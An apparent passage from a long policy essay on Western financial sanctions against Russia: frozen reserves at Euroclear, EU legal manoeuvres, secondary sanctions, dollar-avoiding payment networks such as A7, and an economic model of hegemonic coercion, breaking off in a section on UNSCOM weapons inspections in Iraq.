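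OFAC licensed energy payments from the first day because Treasury officials wanted to spare ordinary people from higher energy prices. *With Lapsing Sanctions Waiver, Trump Tightens the Vise on Russian Energy* (FDD, 2025) counts 13 successive licences. By the end, the exemption applied to 12 sanctioned banks, according to *Trump administration does not extend sanctions loophole for Russian energy payments* (Pavliuk and Pohorilov, 2025). It covered oil, gas, coal, uranium, electricity and wood, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). The last licence expired on 12 March 2025, more than three years into the war (Reuters, *US Treasury confirms expiration of Russian energy financing license*, 2025). Narrower exceptions remained, including one that lets Japan pay for oil from the Sakhalin-2 project through Gazprombank (Global Trade Review, *US tightens sanctions on Russian energy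 trade*).

On 28 February 2022 the US Treasury forbade Americans to deal with Russia's central bank, finance ministry or sovereign wealth fund. Its *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022) described the aim as limiting Russia's ability to prop up a rapidly falling ruble. The United States and its allies had agreed on this step two days earlier, and all of them had to take part because Russia held very little of its reserves in the United States.

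### How Russia's savings came to be in Brussels

Central banks hold most of their foreign currency as government bonds. A securities depository records who owns which bond, collects the interest and principal, and updates the record when somebody sells. Euroclear, in Brussels, is one of the largest depositories in the world. Central banks use it because the institutions they trade with already do, which is also why commercial banks use SWIFT.

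After the American sanctions of 2014 and 2018, Russia had also deliberately moved its reserves towards Europe, selling most of its dollars. According to its central bank, it held about a third of its reserves in euros at the start of 2022 and only about a tenth in dollars. More than a third was in yuan and in gold stored in Russia, which Western governments could not freeze. Moving into euros was a sensible precaution against the United States acting alone, but it did not protect Russia against the United States and the EU acting together.

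Euroclear held €204 billion of Russian state assets in September 2026, nearly all of those in the EU. Much of this has turned into cash. When a bond matures, the issuer pays Euroclear, which would normally pass the money to the Russian central bank within a day or so. Sanctions now prevent that, so the cash accumulates on Euroclear's balance sheet. Euroclear invests it and earns interest that it does not owe to Russia. The assets had generated €3.6 billion in 2026 by late October, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026).

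The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) states that the cash balances accumulating at Euroclear do not belong to the Russian central bank. Euroclear has the cash, and Russia has a claim on Euroclear for the full amount. This let the EU take the income without, in its view, touching Russian property, which matters because international law strongly protects a central bank's property from seizure.

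### From six-monthly renewal to an indefinite freeze

According to the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS, 2025), the EU froze the reserves under its ordinary sanctions rules, which required all 27 member states to agree every six months to renew the freeze. Any one government could therefore have ended the freeze by refusing to renew it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the fear that a veto would force the EU to return the money to Russia. Hungary, which often opposed sanctions, seemed the most likely to veto.

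On 12 December 2025 the EU adopted a new ban on transferring the reserves, this time under Article 122 of its treaty, a clause for economic emergencies that requires only a qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against it. The regulation describes the ban as temporary but sets no end date. The ban lapses once Russia has ended the war, has paid Ukraine enough reparations to rebuild without economic harm to the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The Commission must review it by the end of 2026 and every year after that.

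Lawyers disagree about whether the EU could legally ban the return of this money to Russia. The EU gave economic reasons for the ban. It said that the war had reduced growth in European economies, that governments had spent more than €365 billion shielding households and businesses from energy prices, and that Russia would use any returned money to do more damage, including sabotage inside the EU. The European Commission said the ban complemented the existing sanctions but had a different objective. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the ban is still foreign policy, which requires unanimity, and so breaches the treaties.

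The critics have a good point that a rule that ends only when Russia pays reparations to a third country looks a lot like foreign policy, even if the fiscal harm to Europe is real. But the alternative was to let one of 27 governments force the return of more than €200 billion.

Russia's central bank sued over the ban in the EU's General Court on 27 February 2026, complaining that the ban was indefinite and denied it judicial protection (Paperjam, *Russia's central bank sues EU in Luxembourg over asset freeze*, 2026). The case is T-150/26 (Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). If Russia won, the reserves would not go straight back to Moscow, because the older sanctions rules also cover them, but member states could again veto renewal of the freeze every six months.

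### Spending the income, and perhaps the principal

Since July 2024, Euroclear has made five payments to the EU for Ukraine, worth €8 billion in all, from income on frozen Russian assets. The G7 countries also used the expected income to back loans of about $50 billion to Ukraine, giving it years of interest in advance.

The principal is more contentious. In the autumn of 2025 the Commission proposed a "reparations loan," in which Euroclear would lend its cash to the EU, the EU would lend it on to Ukraine, and Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. Supporters argued that this was not confiscation, since Russia would keep its claim on Euroclear. But if the sanctions ended without reparations, Euroclear would owe Russia some €200 billion and hold a loan to the EU in place of the cash, so somebody would have to cover the difference at short notice. Belgium's prime minister, Bart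 De Wever, did not want Belgium to be liable for a sum equal to about a third of its annual output. EU leaders failed to agree on the loan that December and borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead.

The argument over Russian assets came back in 2026 because the borrowed money is running down. On 18 November the Commission proposed another €45 billion loan for 2027. According to Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026), Edwin De Pauw, a managing director at Euroclear, told the Parliament the next day that no proposal so far had shown how member states would absorb the risk. He also warned that frightened investors would raise the cost of the capital Europe will need to rebuild Ukraine.

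That warning deserves some scepticism. Euroclear has held the frozen money for more than four years and reported record business income in 2026, so immobilising the reserves has not driven its customers away. But spending the principal would be a bigger step, and other central banks, including those of China and the Gulf states, might react more strongly because their own reserves could be at risk.

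Hugo Dixon, an activist who campaigns for using the frozen Russian assets, proposes moving them from Euroclear to a European custodian and reimbursing anyone who loses money as a result. When the Kyiv Independent asked him how the EU would compensate Euroclear or Belgium, he said the EU would have to decide. The plan to use the assets failed over that question in 2025. Senior EU officials said using the assets would be "at the bottom" of their list of options.

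### The fight in the courts

Russia has tried to recover its frozen reserves directly from Euroclear. The Russian business magazine Expert reports that a Moscow court awarded the central bank its full claim of about €200 billion in damages in May 2026, and that an appeal court upheld the judgment (*ЦБ обвинил Евросоюз в изменении законов ради вмешательства в спор с Euroclear*, 2026). Courts in the EU are not allowed to recognise or enforce the judgment, but Russia could try to enforce it in a country without such a rule where Euroclear has assets.

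Euroclear responded by suing Russia's central bank in Belgium to block the ruling (The Moscow Times, *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court*, 2026). On 23 July the EU gave judges in its member countries the power to order a party to drop a Russian case, or to stop trying to enforce a Russian judgment anywhere in the world, and to penalise disobedience in proportion to the possible damage. The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) lists this power among protections against "abusive lawsuits."

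The central bank challenged this rule too, in September. *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports the bank's arguments that the EU wrote the rule to interfere in its dispute with Euroclear and that European courts would indirectly control foreign courts. European companies objected similarly when American sanctions determined whether they could trade with Iran.

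So far the lawsuits have cost Euroclear much less than the assets earn. In 2026 it reported €233 million in direct costs from the sanctions and Russia's countermeasures, including €162 million set aside for claims in Russian courts. It could lose far more if one large enforcement action succeeded in a third country.

### Threatening the banks of third countries

Western sanctions did not stop companies in China, Turkey and the Emirates from selling to Russia, and Russian arms makers bought electronics and machine tools through them. On 22 December 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which made the banks handling these payments choose between them and access to the US financial system, as Congress had done over Iran in 2010. The order lets the Treasury close a foreign bank's US correspondent accounts, or block the bank altogether, if it handles a significant transaction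 involving Russia's military industry.

The order is harsher than the Iran law in one respect, because the Treasury need not show that the bank knew or should have known. A Turkish bank could be sanctioned because its customer sells ball bearings to a Moscow wholesaler that resells them to a tank factory, even if the bank sees only the wholesaler's name. In June 2024 the Treasury widened the definition of military industry to cover everyone it had blocked under its main Russia order, including Sberbank and VTB. Foreign banks that deal with anyone on that list now risk secondary sanctions, as Mondaq notes, even if the business has nothing to do with weapons. The energy licence still protected oil and gas payments until it expired.

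According to Chinese customs figures, China's exports to Russia grew by almost half in 2023, but in March 2024 they were about 16 percent lower than a year earlier, and in April about 14 percent lower. The March figure overstates the order's effect, because China's total exports also fell that month, by about 7.5 percent. In April total exports rose slightly. The gap between the change in exports to Russia and the change in total exports was therefore about 8 percentage points in March and 15 in April.

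Even this comparison is rough. China's exports to Russia had more than doubled in the spring of 2023, as Chinese cars and machines replaced Western ones, and that growth could not last. Turkey's exports to Russia also fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024, but Ankara had been tightening its own controls on sensitive goods since 2023. The evidence for the Emirates is mostly anecdotal. Russian oil companies complained of waiting weeks or months for payments from banks there, as well as from Chinese and Turkish banks. Russia's central bank, which had little reason to overstate the effect of US pressure, blamed payment problems for weak imports in 2024.

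The order probably slowed trade for a while, given the timing and the number of countries involved. It probably did so through over-compliance, as banks that couldn't tell civilian from military goods refused payments for both. Military goods are only a small part of what China and Turkey sell to Russia, so a fall that large in total exports must have consisted mainly of ordinary goods.

The slowdown did not last. China's exports to Russia ended 2024 about 4 percent above their 2023 level. Traders found small banks that did no business in New York and paid intermediaries to handle the money, and Russia's substitute payment systems handled some of the payments. The order seems to have made Russia's imports slower and more expensive, which has some value in a war of attrition, but it did not stop them. The Treasury used it sparingly. In January 2025 it blocked Keremet Bank, in Kyrgyzstan, over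 its dealings with a Russian bank that serves the defence industry. It has not blocked any large Chinese bank.

The EU has since adopted a version of this tool. Its transaction bans now cover banks in Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Azerbaijan, Mongolia and India that it accuses of helping Russia evade sanctions or of connecting to Russia's financial messaging network. The bans bind only EU companies, so they resemble Section 311 more than American secondary sanctions. But they punish foreign banks for business conducted outside the EU, and in 2018 European governments called it illegitimate for the United States to do that.

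### Did the sanctions work?

The financial shock was severe but short. The ruble fell from about 80 to the dollar to about 120 within weeks. Russia's central bank raised its interest rate from 9.5 to 20 percent, restricted withdrawals of foreign currency and made exporters convert most of their foreign earnings into rubles. Inflation reached almost 18 percent in April. By May the ruble was stronger than before the invasion.

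Energy exports explain most of that recovery. Russia's current account surplus, broadly what it earned abroad minus what it spent there, was more than $200 billion in 2022. The allies had frozen about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, but their energy exemptions let it earn about two-thirds of that amount in one year. They exempted energy because Europe could not have replaced Russian gas at once, and a sudden loss of Russian oil might have raised prices so far that Russia earned as much from smaller exports. The reserve freeze was meant to cause a currency crisis, but such a crisis doesn't last long in a country with a huge trade surplus.

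Output held up too. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5 percent that year, but it shrank by less than 2 percent. It then grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years. Much of that growth came from military spending, as EU governments acknowledged in their regulation of December 2025. Shells fired in Ukraine count toward output but do not make Russians richer. Growth slowed sharply in 2025. The Commission reported a contraction of 0.2 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and forecast growth of 1.3 percent for the year.

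Russia's trade changed direction more than it shrank. EU exports to Russia were 66 percent lower in 2025 than in 2021, and EU imports from Russia were 83 percent lower. China and other countries replaced much of what the EU had sold to Russia, and Indian and Chinese refiners bought oil that had previously gone to Europe.

People who think the sanctions worked usually compare Russia's position with what it could have afforded without them. They argue that Russia could not spend the frozen reserves on the war, that its companies pay more for worse components, and that the state has used up its financial cushion. The European Commission says that more than two-thirds of the liquid assets in Russia's sovereign wealth fund are gone, and that EU payments for Russian energy in 2025 were 85 percent below their 2021 level. Comparing against a Russia without sanctions is the stronger way to judge them,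 because it tries to measure what they changed and not merely what happened, but nobody can observe that Russia. Some of the Commission's figures would have moved anyway, since Russia itself cut off much of Europe's gas in 2022 and a war of that size would drain a wealth fund even without sanctions.

People who think the sanctions failed judge them by the purpose that governments announced. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, says Russia will negotiate an end to the war only under pressure, and that sanctions add to that pressure. In November 2026 Russia was still fighting, and the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, was promising more sanctions until Russia showed "genuine intent" for peace. By that standard, more than four years of sanctions have not yet succeeded. In a July 2026 press release, the Commission claimed that sanctions had "effectively cut Russia off from the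 global financial system", but it also announced measures against dozens more Russian banks, which suggests that the cutoff was incomplete.

The evidence suggests that the sanctions raised the cost of the war and reduced what Russia could spend, though it is hard to say by how much, and that they didn't change what its government wanted. Earlier limits on energy revenue would probably have done more than cutting another hundred banks off from SWIFT. Governments put off those limits because they would have cost Western voters more.

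### What a coalition can do that one state cannot

The measures against Russia had one great advantage over the American campaign against Iran in 2018, because European law required what Washington wanted and no European government tried to protect companies that left Russia. The United States acting alone could have frozen only a few billion dollars of Russia's reserves, since the rest were outside its reach, as Farrell and Newman's account would predict.

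Acting together also gave individual members power over the result. For almost four years, any EU government could have ended the freeze, until the EU used a disputed emergency clause to remove that power. Belgium, which hosts the hub and would be the first to bear any losses, did more than any other member to stop the reparations loan. These vetoes restrained the use of the hub, while the US Treasury faces no comparable restraint when it acts alone against a small bank.

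In October 2026 the coalition split again, this time because Washington eased sanctions. The war with Iran had pushed American diesel to $6.31 a gallon, from $3.65 a year earlier. President Trump announced a deal for Russia to supply diesel, and on 9 October OFAC licensed the trade until April 2027. Legal 500's *OFAC Update* (2026) reports that a week later he waived sanctions and tariffs that Congress had just made mandatory under the Lindsey Graham Act, two days before they were due to take effect. Miyares's *Inside the legal design of America's Russia sanctions U-turn* (2026) points out that the licence lets banks around the world take dollar payments for Russian diesel. Russia made no concession to Ukraine in return. The National's *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027* (2026) reported that the deal deepened the rift between Washington and Europe. Five weeks later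 the EU froze the assets of nearly 50 more Russian banks and financial firms.

The United States and Europe can each lift only the restrictions they control. Washington can license dollar clearing for Russia again, and Europe cannot stop it. UNN's *The United States allowed Lukoil to continue operating abroad despite sanctions* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that American officials offered to unfreeze billions of dollars of Russian assets in exchange for a partial ceasefire. They could deliver only the assets under American jurisdiction. Most of the frozen money is at Euroclear, and European governments would have to decide to release it. Washington could try to force that decision, as it forced SWIFT to comply in 2018, because Euroclear also does a great deal of business in dollars.

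## Payment systems built to avoid the dollar

After 2022, any government that feared Western sanctions had a reason to want a way to make foreign payments that Washington and Brussels could not block. Building one is hard because the dollar system has several parts. SWIFT carries the payment instructions, banks in New York hold the accounts, and nearly every seller accepts dollars. A rival that replaces only one of these parts leaves its users dependent on the others.

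### Messages, yuan and central-bank money

After the sanctions of 2014, Russia began by developing a financial messaging system, SPFS (System for Transfer of Financial Messages). Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) suggest in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that SPFS may have reduced the impact when Western governments disconnected Russian banks from SWIFT.

SPFS replaces payment messaging, the part of the system that Russia could most easily do without. Suppose the importer in Moscow uses it to pay $1 million for machine parts from Istanbul. If the Turkish bank has joined SPFS, it can read the instruction at once, but it still needs to receive the money in an account it can use. Joining makes Russian messages more convenient to read, but it would also expose the bank to the EU's transaction bans, and the bank could lose its European business.

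China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) carries payment messages and also settles the payments, in yuan. To pay for the yarn through CIPS, the Turkish bank would have to obtain yuan, probably by selling lira for dollars first. The exporter in Mumbai would then receive yuan. An exporter who buys Chinese machinery can spend them directly, but others have to sell them or find a safe place to keep them. Clayton and colleagues see this as one reason China has opened its bond market to foreigners, since people are more willing to accept a currency if they can easily move it into and out of bonds. CIPS users also have to trust Beijing's laws and promises, which the economists count as one of the system's main handicaps.

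CIPS is also exposed to US pressure through its members' other business. A yuan payment needs no American bank, but most large Chinese banks have accounts in New York, and the US Treasury can threaten those accounts. This helps explain why Russian companies faced payment delays at Chinese banks in 2024 despite CIPS.

Central bank platforms such as mBridge are an attempt to make cross-border payments without correspondent accounts. A Turkish bank could pay an Indian one with digital money issued by a central bank, and both balances would change on a shared ledger instead of in the books of a bank in New York. Washington would have no American institution to order to block the payment, but it could still threaten the participating banks' dollar accounts. The Indian bank would also have to accept lira, or the Turkish bank would have to find rupees. INSTEX, the European channel for trade with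 Iran, had a similar weakness because trade had to balance in both directions. The dollar avoids this problem because a bank that receives more dollars than it needs can always pass them on.

### A7 and its intermediaries

A7 instead hides payments inside the existing banking system. Promsvyazbank, a Russian state-owned bank tied to the military, set up the network in late 2024 with Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan oligarch who lives in Russia, according to The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor's Russia-linked A7 payment network*.

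A7 relies on what the US Treasury calls sub-agents, which are companies in third countries. If the Moscow importer paid for the machine parts through A7, the supplier in Istanbul might receive the $1 million from a trading company in Dubai, with an invoice for some harmless product. According to the Treasury, sub-agents falsify trade documents and descriptions of goods to make such payments look routine. The network is also associated with a stablecoin called A7A5, a digital token meant to keep a fixed value against an ordinary currency.

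On 1 October 2026 OFAC designated A7 as a significant transnational criminal organization, which froze its property under American jurisdiction. FinCEN proposed a rule that would ban fund transfers involving A7's sub-agents. The proposal lists six of them, all in the Emirates, according to National Law Review. Two of the six, Gimli Trade and Galadriel Trading, are named after Tolkien characters, which suggests that such companies take little effort to set up and that A7 could easily replace them.

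Two estimates of A7's size differ widely. *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026), a Treasury announcement reprinted by Newsroom America, reports that A7 said in January 2026 that it handled more than 2,000 transactions a day and had moved 7.5 trillion rubles, about $91.5 billion. That would equal about 13 percent of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. FinCEN found only about $17 billion passing through the sub-agents between January 2025 and June 2026, less than a fifth of A7's figure even though FinCEN's covers a longer period. The gap is probably there because FinCEN sees mainly what banks report, and because A7 had a reason to overstate its size, since looking large attracts customers to a payment network.

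Even the larger figure, the total A7 claims to have handled, would be less than 5 percent of an average day's dollar payments on CHIPS in 2025. For Russia, the comparison with its own trade matters more, because a channel carrying even 3 or 4 percent of a country's trade can keep a number of important factories supplied.

The Treasury presented the measures as part of its campaign against Iran. Shafaq News' *US targets A7 network over Iran sanctions evasion* reports that two related sub-agents received nearly $140 million from entities linked to Iranian sanctions evasion, and that another sent about $1.6 million to a company linked to weapons procurement. Together, these payments are less than 1 percent of the $17 billion. There may be other such payments, but the network appears to serve mainly Russian trade, with Iran as a secondary customer. The Business Times' *The cost of keeping Hong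 Kong and Singapore financially open* notes that A7 denies helping Iran and its proxies.

A7 depends heavily on the banks it is meant to get around. According to FinCEN, its intermediaries had accounts at about 435 institutions in at least 83 countries (Greenberg, 2026, *U.S. Targets A7 Network Over Alleged Role in Iran Sanctions Evasion*). Many of those institutions presumably need correspondent accounts in New York and would close an intermediary's account if they recognised its link to A7. The network therefore works only while its intermediaries look like ordinary companies.

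Sanctions had not stopped the A7 network by the summer of 2026. The United States first sanctioned several A7 companies in August 2025, and the EU sanctioned others in July 2026. Meanwhile, the network opened an office in Nigeria. A7 can keep registering new companies to get around a blacklist more easily than a bank can change its name.

### Why a hub's usefulness gives its owner power

These alternatives all cost more or do less than the dollar system. In a model by Clayton and colleagues, the network effects that make a large hub useful also leave every rival small and less useful. Being excluded from the hub therefore hurts more, which is why governments might still want an alternative.

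Suppose a Turkish bank would earn $100 million a year using both the American system and a Turkish one, but only $60 million using the Turkish one alone. Economists call the $60 million the bank's outside option, meaning what it can get if it refuses a demand. The United States can therefore demand anything that costs the bank up to $40 million a year, and the model defines power as this gap. If a demand cost more, the bank would do better to refuse and lose access to the American system.

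In the model, each government first taxes or subsidises its own banks' use of the two kinds of payment system. The country that controls the hub, called the hegemon, then makes each foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which may require a payment or a change in its business, and threatens to exclude the bank if it refuses. Finally, the banks accept or refuse and do their business.

The economists compare several versions of this world:

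- **A planner acting for everyone** subsidises both kinds of system, because each new user benefits the others. The right subsidy is *ξ*/(1 + *ξ*) of the price, where *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) measures how strongly a system improves with use. If *ξ* is 0.1, the subsidy is about 9 percent.
- **Many governments with no hegemon** subsidise their home systems at that rate and leave the global one alone, since most of the benefit would go to foreigners. Banks use the global system too little, but they do use it.
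- **A hegemon that meets no resistance** encourages the use of its own system as strongly as the planner would, because it can collect the gains. It also discourages foreign systems in order to weaken the outside option.
- **A hegemon whose demands other governments expect** loses its customers. Each government bans its banks from using the hub.

Under these assumptions, Turkey does better with the ban, even though it looks self-destructive. Turkey expects the United States to take the whole $40 million, which would leave the bank with $60 million whether or not it uses the hub. Payments sent through New York also take users away from the Turkish system, which makes that system worse and might lower the outside option from $60 million to $55 million.

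Other governments reason the same way, and each departure makes the hub less useful to those that remain. The economists call this a "fragmentation doom loop." Everyone ends up worse off than in a world with the same global system but no hegemon, because each government protects itself without considering the harm to the others.

No such collapse has happened, and the economists call full fragmentation an extreme outcome. In their more general model, countries only tend to move away from whatever the hegemon controls. The simple version is wrong mainly because it assumes the hegemon takes everything it can. If the US government tells the Turkish bank to drop one exporter, that might cost the bank $1 million of the $40 million it gains from the hub. That gives the bank little reason to leave and the Turkish government little reason to make it.

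The hegemon can therefore gain by committing to limits on its own power. Suppose the United States could credibly promise to take only a tenth of what the bank earns. The bank would keep $90 million, more than its $60 million outside option, and the United States would collect $10 million, whereas a ban would leave it with nothing. Clayton and colleagues interpret international organisations such as the World Trade Organization partly as limits that powerful countries accept to keep others in the system.

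The 2010 agreement on SWIFT's records partly fits the model, since Washington accepted limits and Europe kept sending the data. But the model assumes a hegemon with the foresight to limit itself, and in this case Europe, which had a veto, seems to have forced Washington to accept the limits.

### How much a small alternative is worth

Clayton and colleagues also estimate how much power a hegemon has. A simplified version of their formula gives the loss to a country's producers when the hegemon cuts off a sector:

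*loss* = (*b* / (*s* − 1)) × ln(1 / (1 − *w*))

Here *b* is the share of producers' spending that goes to the sector and *w* is the share of the sector's supply that the hegemon controls. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily buyers can replace one country's supply with another's, and it must be greater than 1. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm. The answer is in log points, which are close to percentages when small, so a loss of 0.06 means profits fall by about 6 percent.

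This version assumes that the country buys all its financial services abroad, and it leaves out a multiplier for the effect on profits. The paper's formula for one sector is:

*loss* = (*β* / (1 − *β*)) × (*b* / (1 − *d*)) × ln(1 − *f* + *f* × (1 − *w*)^((*d* − 1) / (*s* − 1)))

*f* is the share of the sector's spending that goes to foreign suppliers, and *d* measures how easily domestic suppliers can replace them. The economists set *β* (beta), which describes how output grows with inputs, at 0.8, which makes the multiplier 4. If *f* is 1, the formula is 4 times the simplified one.

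The table uses *b* = 0.05 throughout. The simplified column uses *s* = 2. The other column uses the paper's values of *s* = 1.78 and *d* = 0.89, and the paper's cross-country average of 17 percent for *f*.

| Share the hegemon controls | Loss, simplified formula | Loss, full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 0.230 | 0.263 |
| 90 percent | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 80 percent | 0.080 | 0.077 |
| 70 percent | 0.060 | 0.056 |

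The two columns are close because leaving out the multiplier understates the loss by about as much as ignoring domestic suppliers overstates it. The agreement depends on these particular averages and would not hold for a country with a very large or very small domestic financial sector.

A loss of 0.115 means that profits fall by about 11 percent. In the model, profits are about a fifth of national income, so the country loses roughly 2 percent of its income. The formula assumes companies have fully adjusted to losing a supplier, so losses would be larger in the first weeks.

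The simplified formula shows most clearly that the biggest gains in safety come from having any usable alternative at all, even a small one. When the hegemon's share falls from 99 to 90 percent, the potential loss halves, since ln 100 is twice ln 10. A further fall to 80 percent cuts the remaining loss by only about a third in either column, though Clayton and colleagues describe it as an "enormous" loss of power.

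The rival's owner also gains little power. If China supplied 10 percent of a country's foreign financial services and then withdrew them, the simplified formula gives a loss of only about 0.005. A country could protect itself from Washington this way without becoming dependent on Beijing. The economists conclude that modest diversification could make countries much more secure, as long as they aimed it at the few sectors where one power controls nearly everything.

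This conclusion depends on which formula is used. An earlier version of *A theory of economic coercion and fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) used an approximation in which the loss rises in proportion to the hegemon's share, so going from 99 to 90 percent would reduce the loss by only 9 percent. The newer formula is better here because the approximation works well for minor suppliers but badly for near-monopolies. However, the newer formula's results depend heavily on the last few percentage points of the hegemon's share, which are hard to measure.

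The ease of substitution is also uncertain. At a 90 percent share, the simplified formula gives a loss of 0.58 if *s* is 1.2 but 0.06 if *s* is 3. The economists' 1.78 is an average of earlier estimates of 1.6 for financial services and 2.2 for insurance. Their data combine insurance with finance, and their model treats messaging, clearing, custody and lending as a single service, so they don't measure the harm to a country that loses only its dollar accounts, which may be the hardest service to replace.

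### Russia as a test

Russia comes closest to a real test, because it prepared for sanctions after 2014. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies supplied about 93 percent of Russia's imported financial services before 2014 and about 84 percent afterwards. Russia also spent less on foreign finance overall, and together these changes would have roughly halved the coalition's financial power over it. In the simplified formula, the lower share alone cuts that power by nearly a third, and the lower spending explains the rest.

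The economists suggest that this partly explains why the 2022 financial sanctions had less effect than expected. The timing fits, but Russia's energy exports better explain the recovery. Oil income lets producers survive expensive payments that would otherwise ruin them.

The economists also acknowledge that the underlying data are weak. They compared four measures of Russia's financial imports. The coalition's share falls in both their preferred series and one based on exporters' reports, but the two end at different levels. A series based on international input-output tables barely changes. Russia's own reports drop to zero in the later years, probably because data are missing.

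Even the preferred series has Belgium, Britain, Cyprus and Ireland as Russia's four largest suppliers of foreign financial services in 2024, together supplying about 58 percent of the total. If that is right, Russia was still buying most of these services in Europe two years after the invasion. If it is wrong, the estimate of Russia's diversification is unreliable too. The records probably also miss business with China and other countries that help Russia get around sanctions, in which case Russia had diversified more than the figures show.

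### Does overuse destroy the weapon?

The model supports a version of the common warning that a government that keeps using a financial hub as a weapon will drive away its users and lose the hub. The risk depends on how much the hegemon takes from ordinary users, and the number of sanctions is a poor measure of that. A bank in Mumbai loses very little from a thousand sanctions on Iranian front companies, but a single demand that it stop financing purchases of Russian oil could cost the bank and India a great deal.

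By that measure the burden has grown. A bank now has to ask whether a new trading company in Dubai belongs to a network like A7, which is harder than checking names against a list. The Business Times points out that such checks are expensive, that the warning signs are hard to interpret, and that financial centres such as Hong Kong and Singapore suffer when banks give up the business instead. Every user of the dollar system bears this cost, even those with no connection to Iran or Russia. But the cost would have to be very large to outweigh the system's advantages, and each bank can reduce it by turning away the riskiest customers, which is cheaper than moving to another system.

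The clearest evidence of diversification comes from Russia and China, which were already under sanctions or worried about them. Clayton and colleagues also mention SFMS, a messaging system that India has launched. They think it is easy to dismiss such systems as potential rivals to the Western one, but much harder to rule out that they could supply 10 percent of financial services in many small and medium-sized countries.

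Dollar clearing, however, has kept growing. The average value of payments on CHIPS rose by about 10 percent between 2025 and the first months of 2026, even as Washington threatened more foreign banks. That total includes domestic American business and rises with prices, so it rules out a general flight from the dollar but could hide departures by particular countries. The behaviour of people with strong reasons to leave is better evidence. A Chinese supplier asked an Iranian company for payment in dollars cleared through New York, and A7's sub-agents still rely on ordinary banks in dozens of countries.

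The dollar's share of a central bank's reserves, though often cited in this debate, is a poor guide to how safe they are from sanctions. Russia had successfully diversified away from the dollar before 2022, but the freeze that year also covered its euros.

Market shares have a similar weakness, which also affects the formula. The formula's *w* is based on who supplies a service, but a country's protection depends on how many suppliers would defy an American order. Suppose Chinese banks provide 10 percent of a country's foreign financial services. The nominal American-led share is 90 percent and the potential loss is 0.115. If four-fifths of that Chinese business goes through banks that would obey Washington to protect their New York accounts, the effective share is 98 percent and the loss is about 0.20, so most of the protection is gone. Banks with little to lose by defying Washington, like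 the Bank of Kunlun, tend to be too small to handle China's ordinary trade.

The claim that overuse is destroying the weapon would need evidence that countries not under sanctions are moving routine trade, such as yarn payments, to other systems, and that large banks on those systems keep making payments after Washington tells them to stop. A series of sanctions on similar targets with weaker and weaker effects would also support the claim, provided nothing else, such as a rise in oil prices, explained the difference.

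The dollar's large global share isn't enough to prove the sceptics right, because a rival with a tenth of the market in the right places could take away half of the power the dollar gives the United States. Sceptics would need to show that alternatives remain tiny within individual medium-sized countries, or that countries with a working alternative still give in to American demands. The delays at Chinese banks in 2024 support the sceptics on this, but China's exports to Russia then recovered, which suggests an alternative good enough to keep trade going, though slower and more expensive than the system it replaced.

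A serious break with Europe would reduce Washington's financial power more than years of growth in Chinese payment systems such as CIPS. The estimates of near-total control over finance are for a coalition that includes the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan. If the United States alone supplied 40 percent of a country's foreign financial services, the simplified formula would give a loss of about 0.03 from an American cutoff, compared with 0.115 if the coalition supplied 90 percent and acted together. But as SWIFT's disconnection of Iranian banks in 2018 showed, European governments would have to end their own banks' dependence on New York before their disagreement with Washington could protect anyone else.

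## Weapons inspection as shared safety infrastructure

Banks built their payment networks for business, and governments later found other uses for them. States, by contrast, design weapons inspection for safety, and they know from the start that whoever has the best spies will be tempted to exploit it. UN inspectors in Iraq had little protection against this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the network that monitors for nuclear tests have more, though these protections also limit what they can do.

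### Inspectors on loan

After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to enforce the order, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. Iraq accepted the inspections as a condition of the ceasefire, so it had far less choice than a bank joining SWIFT.

The United Nations' *Report of the First Panel* (1999) credits UNSCOM with accounting for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported, and with destroying or certifying the destruction of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. UNSCOM also uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had hidden until 1995.

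But UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, and Iraq was hiding things from it. Governments supplied the aerial photographs and the tips. They also lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying them, as the United Nations (2000) later acknowledged. More than 40 countries helped, according to RFE/RL (1999), but only a few could decode Iraqi radio traffic.

### What Washington admitted

Iraqi security units used coded radio to warn weapons sites that inspectors were coming. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that the inspector Scott Ritter, a former US marine, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial scanners that his colleagues could carry to record these messages. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved the plan in 1996. Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. The results came back too late to catch anyone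 in the act, but they helped the inspectors understand how Iraq hid its weapons.

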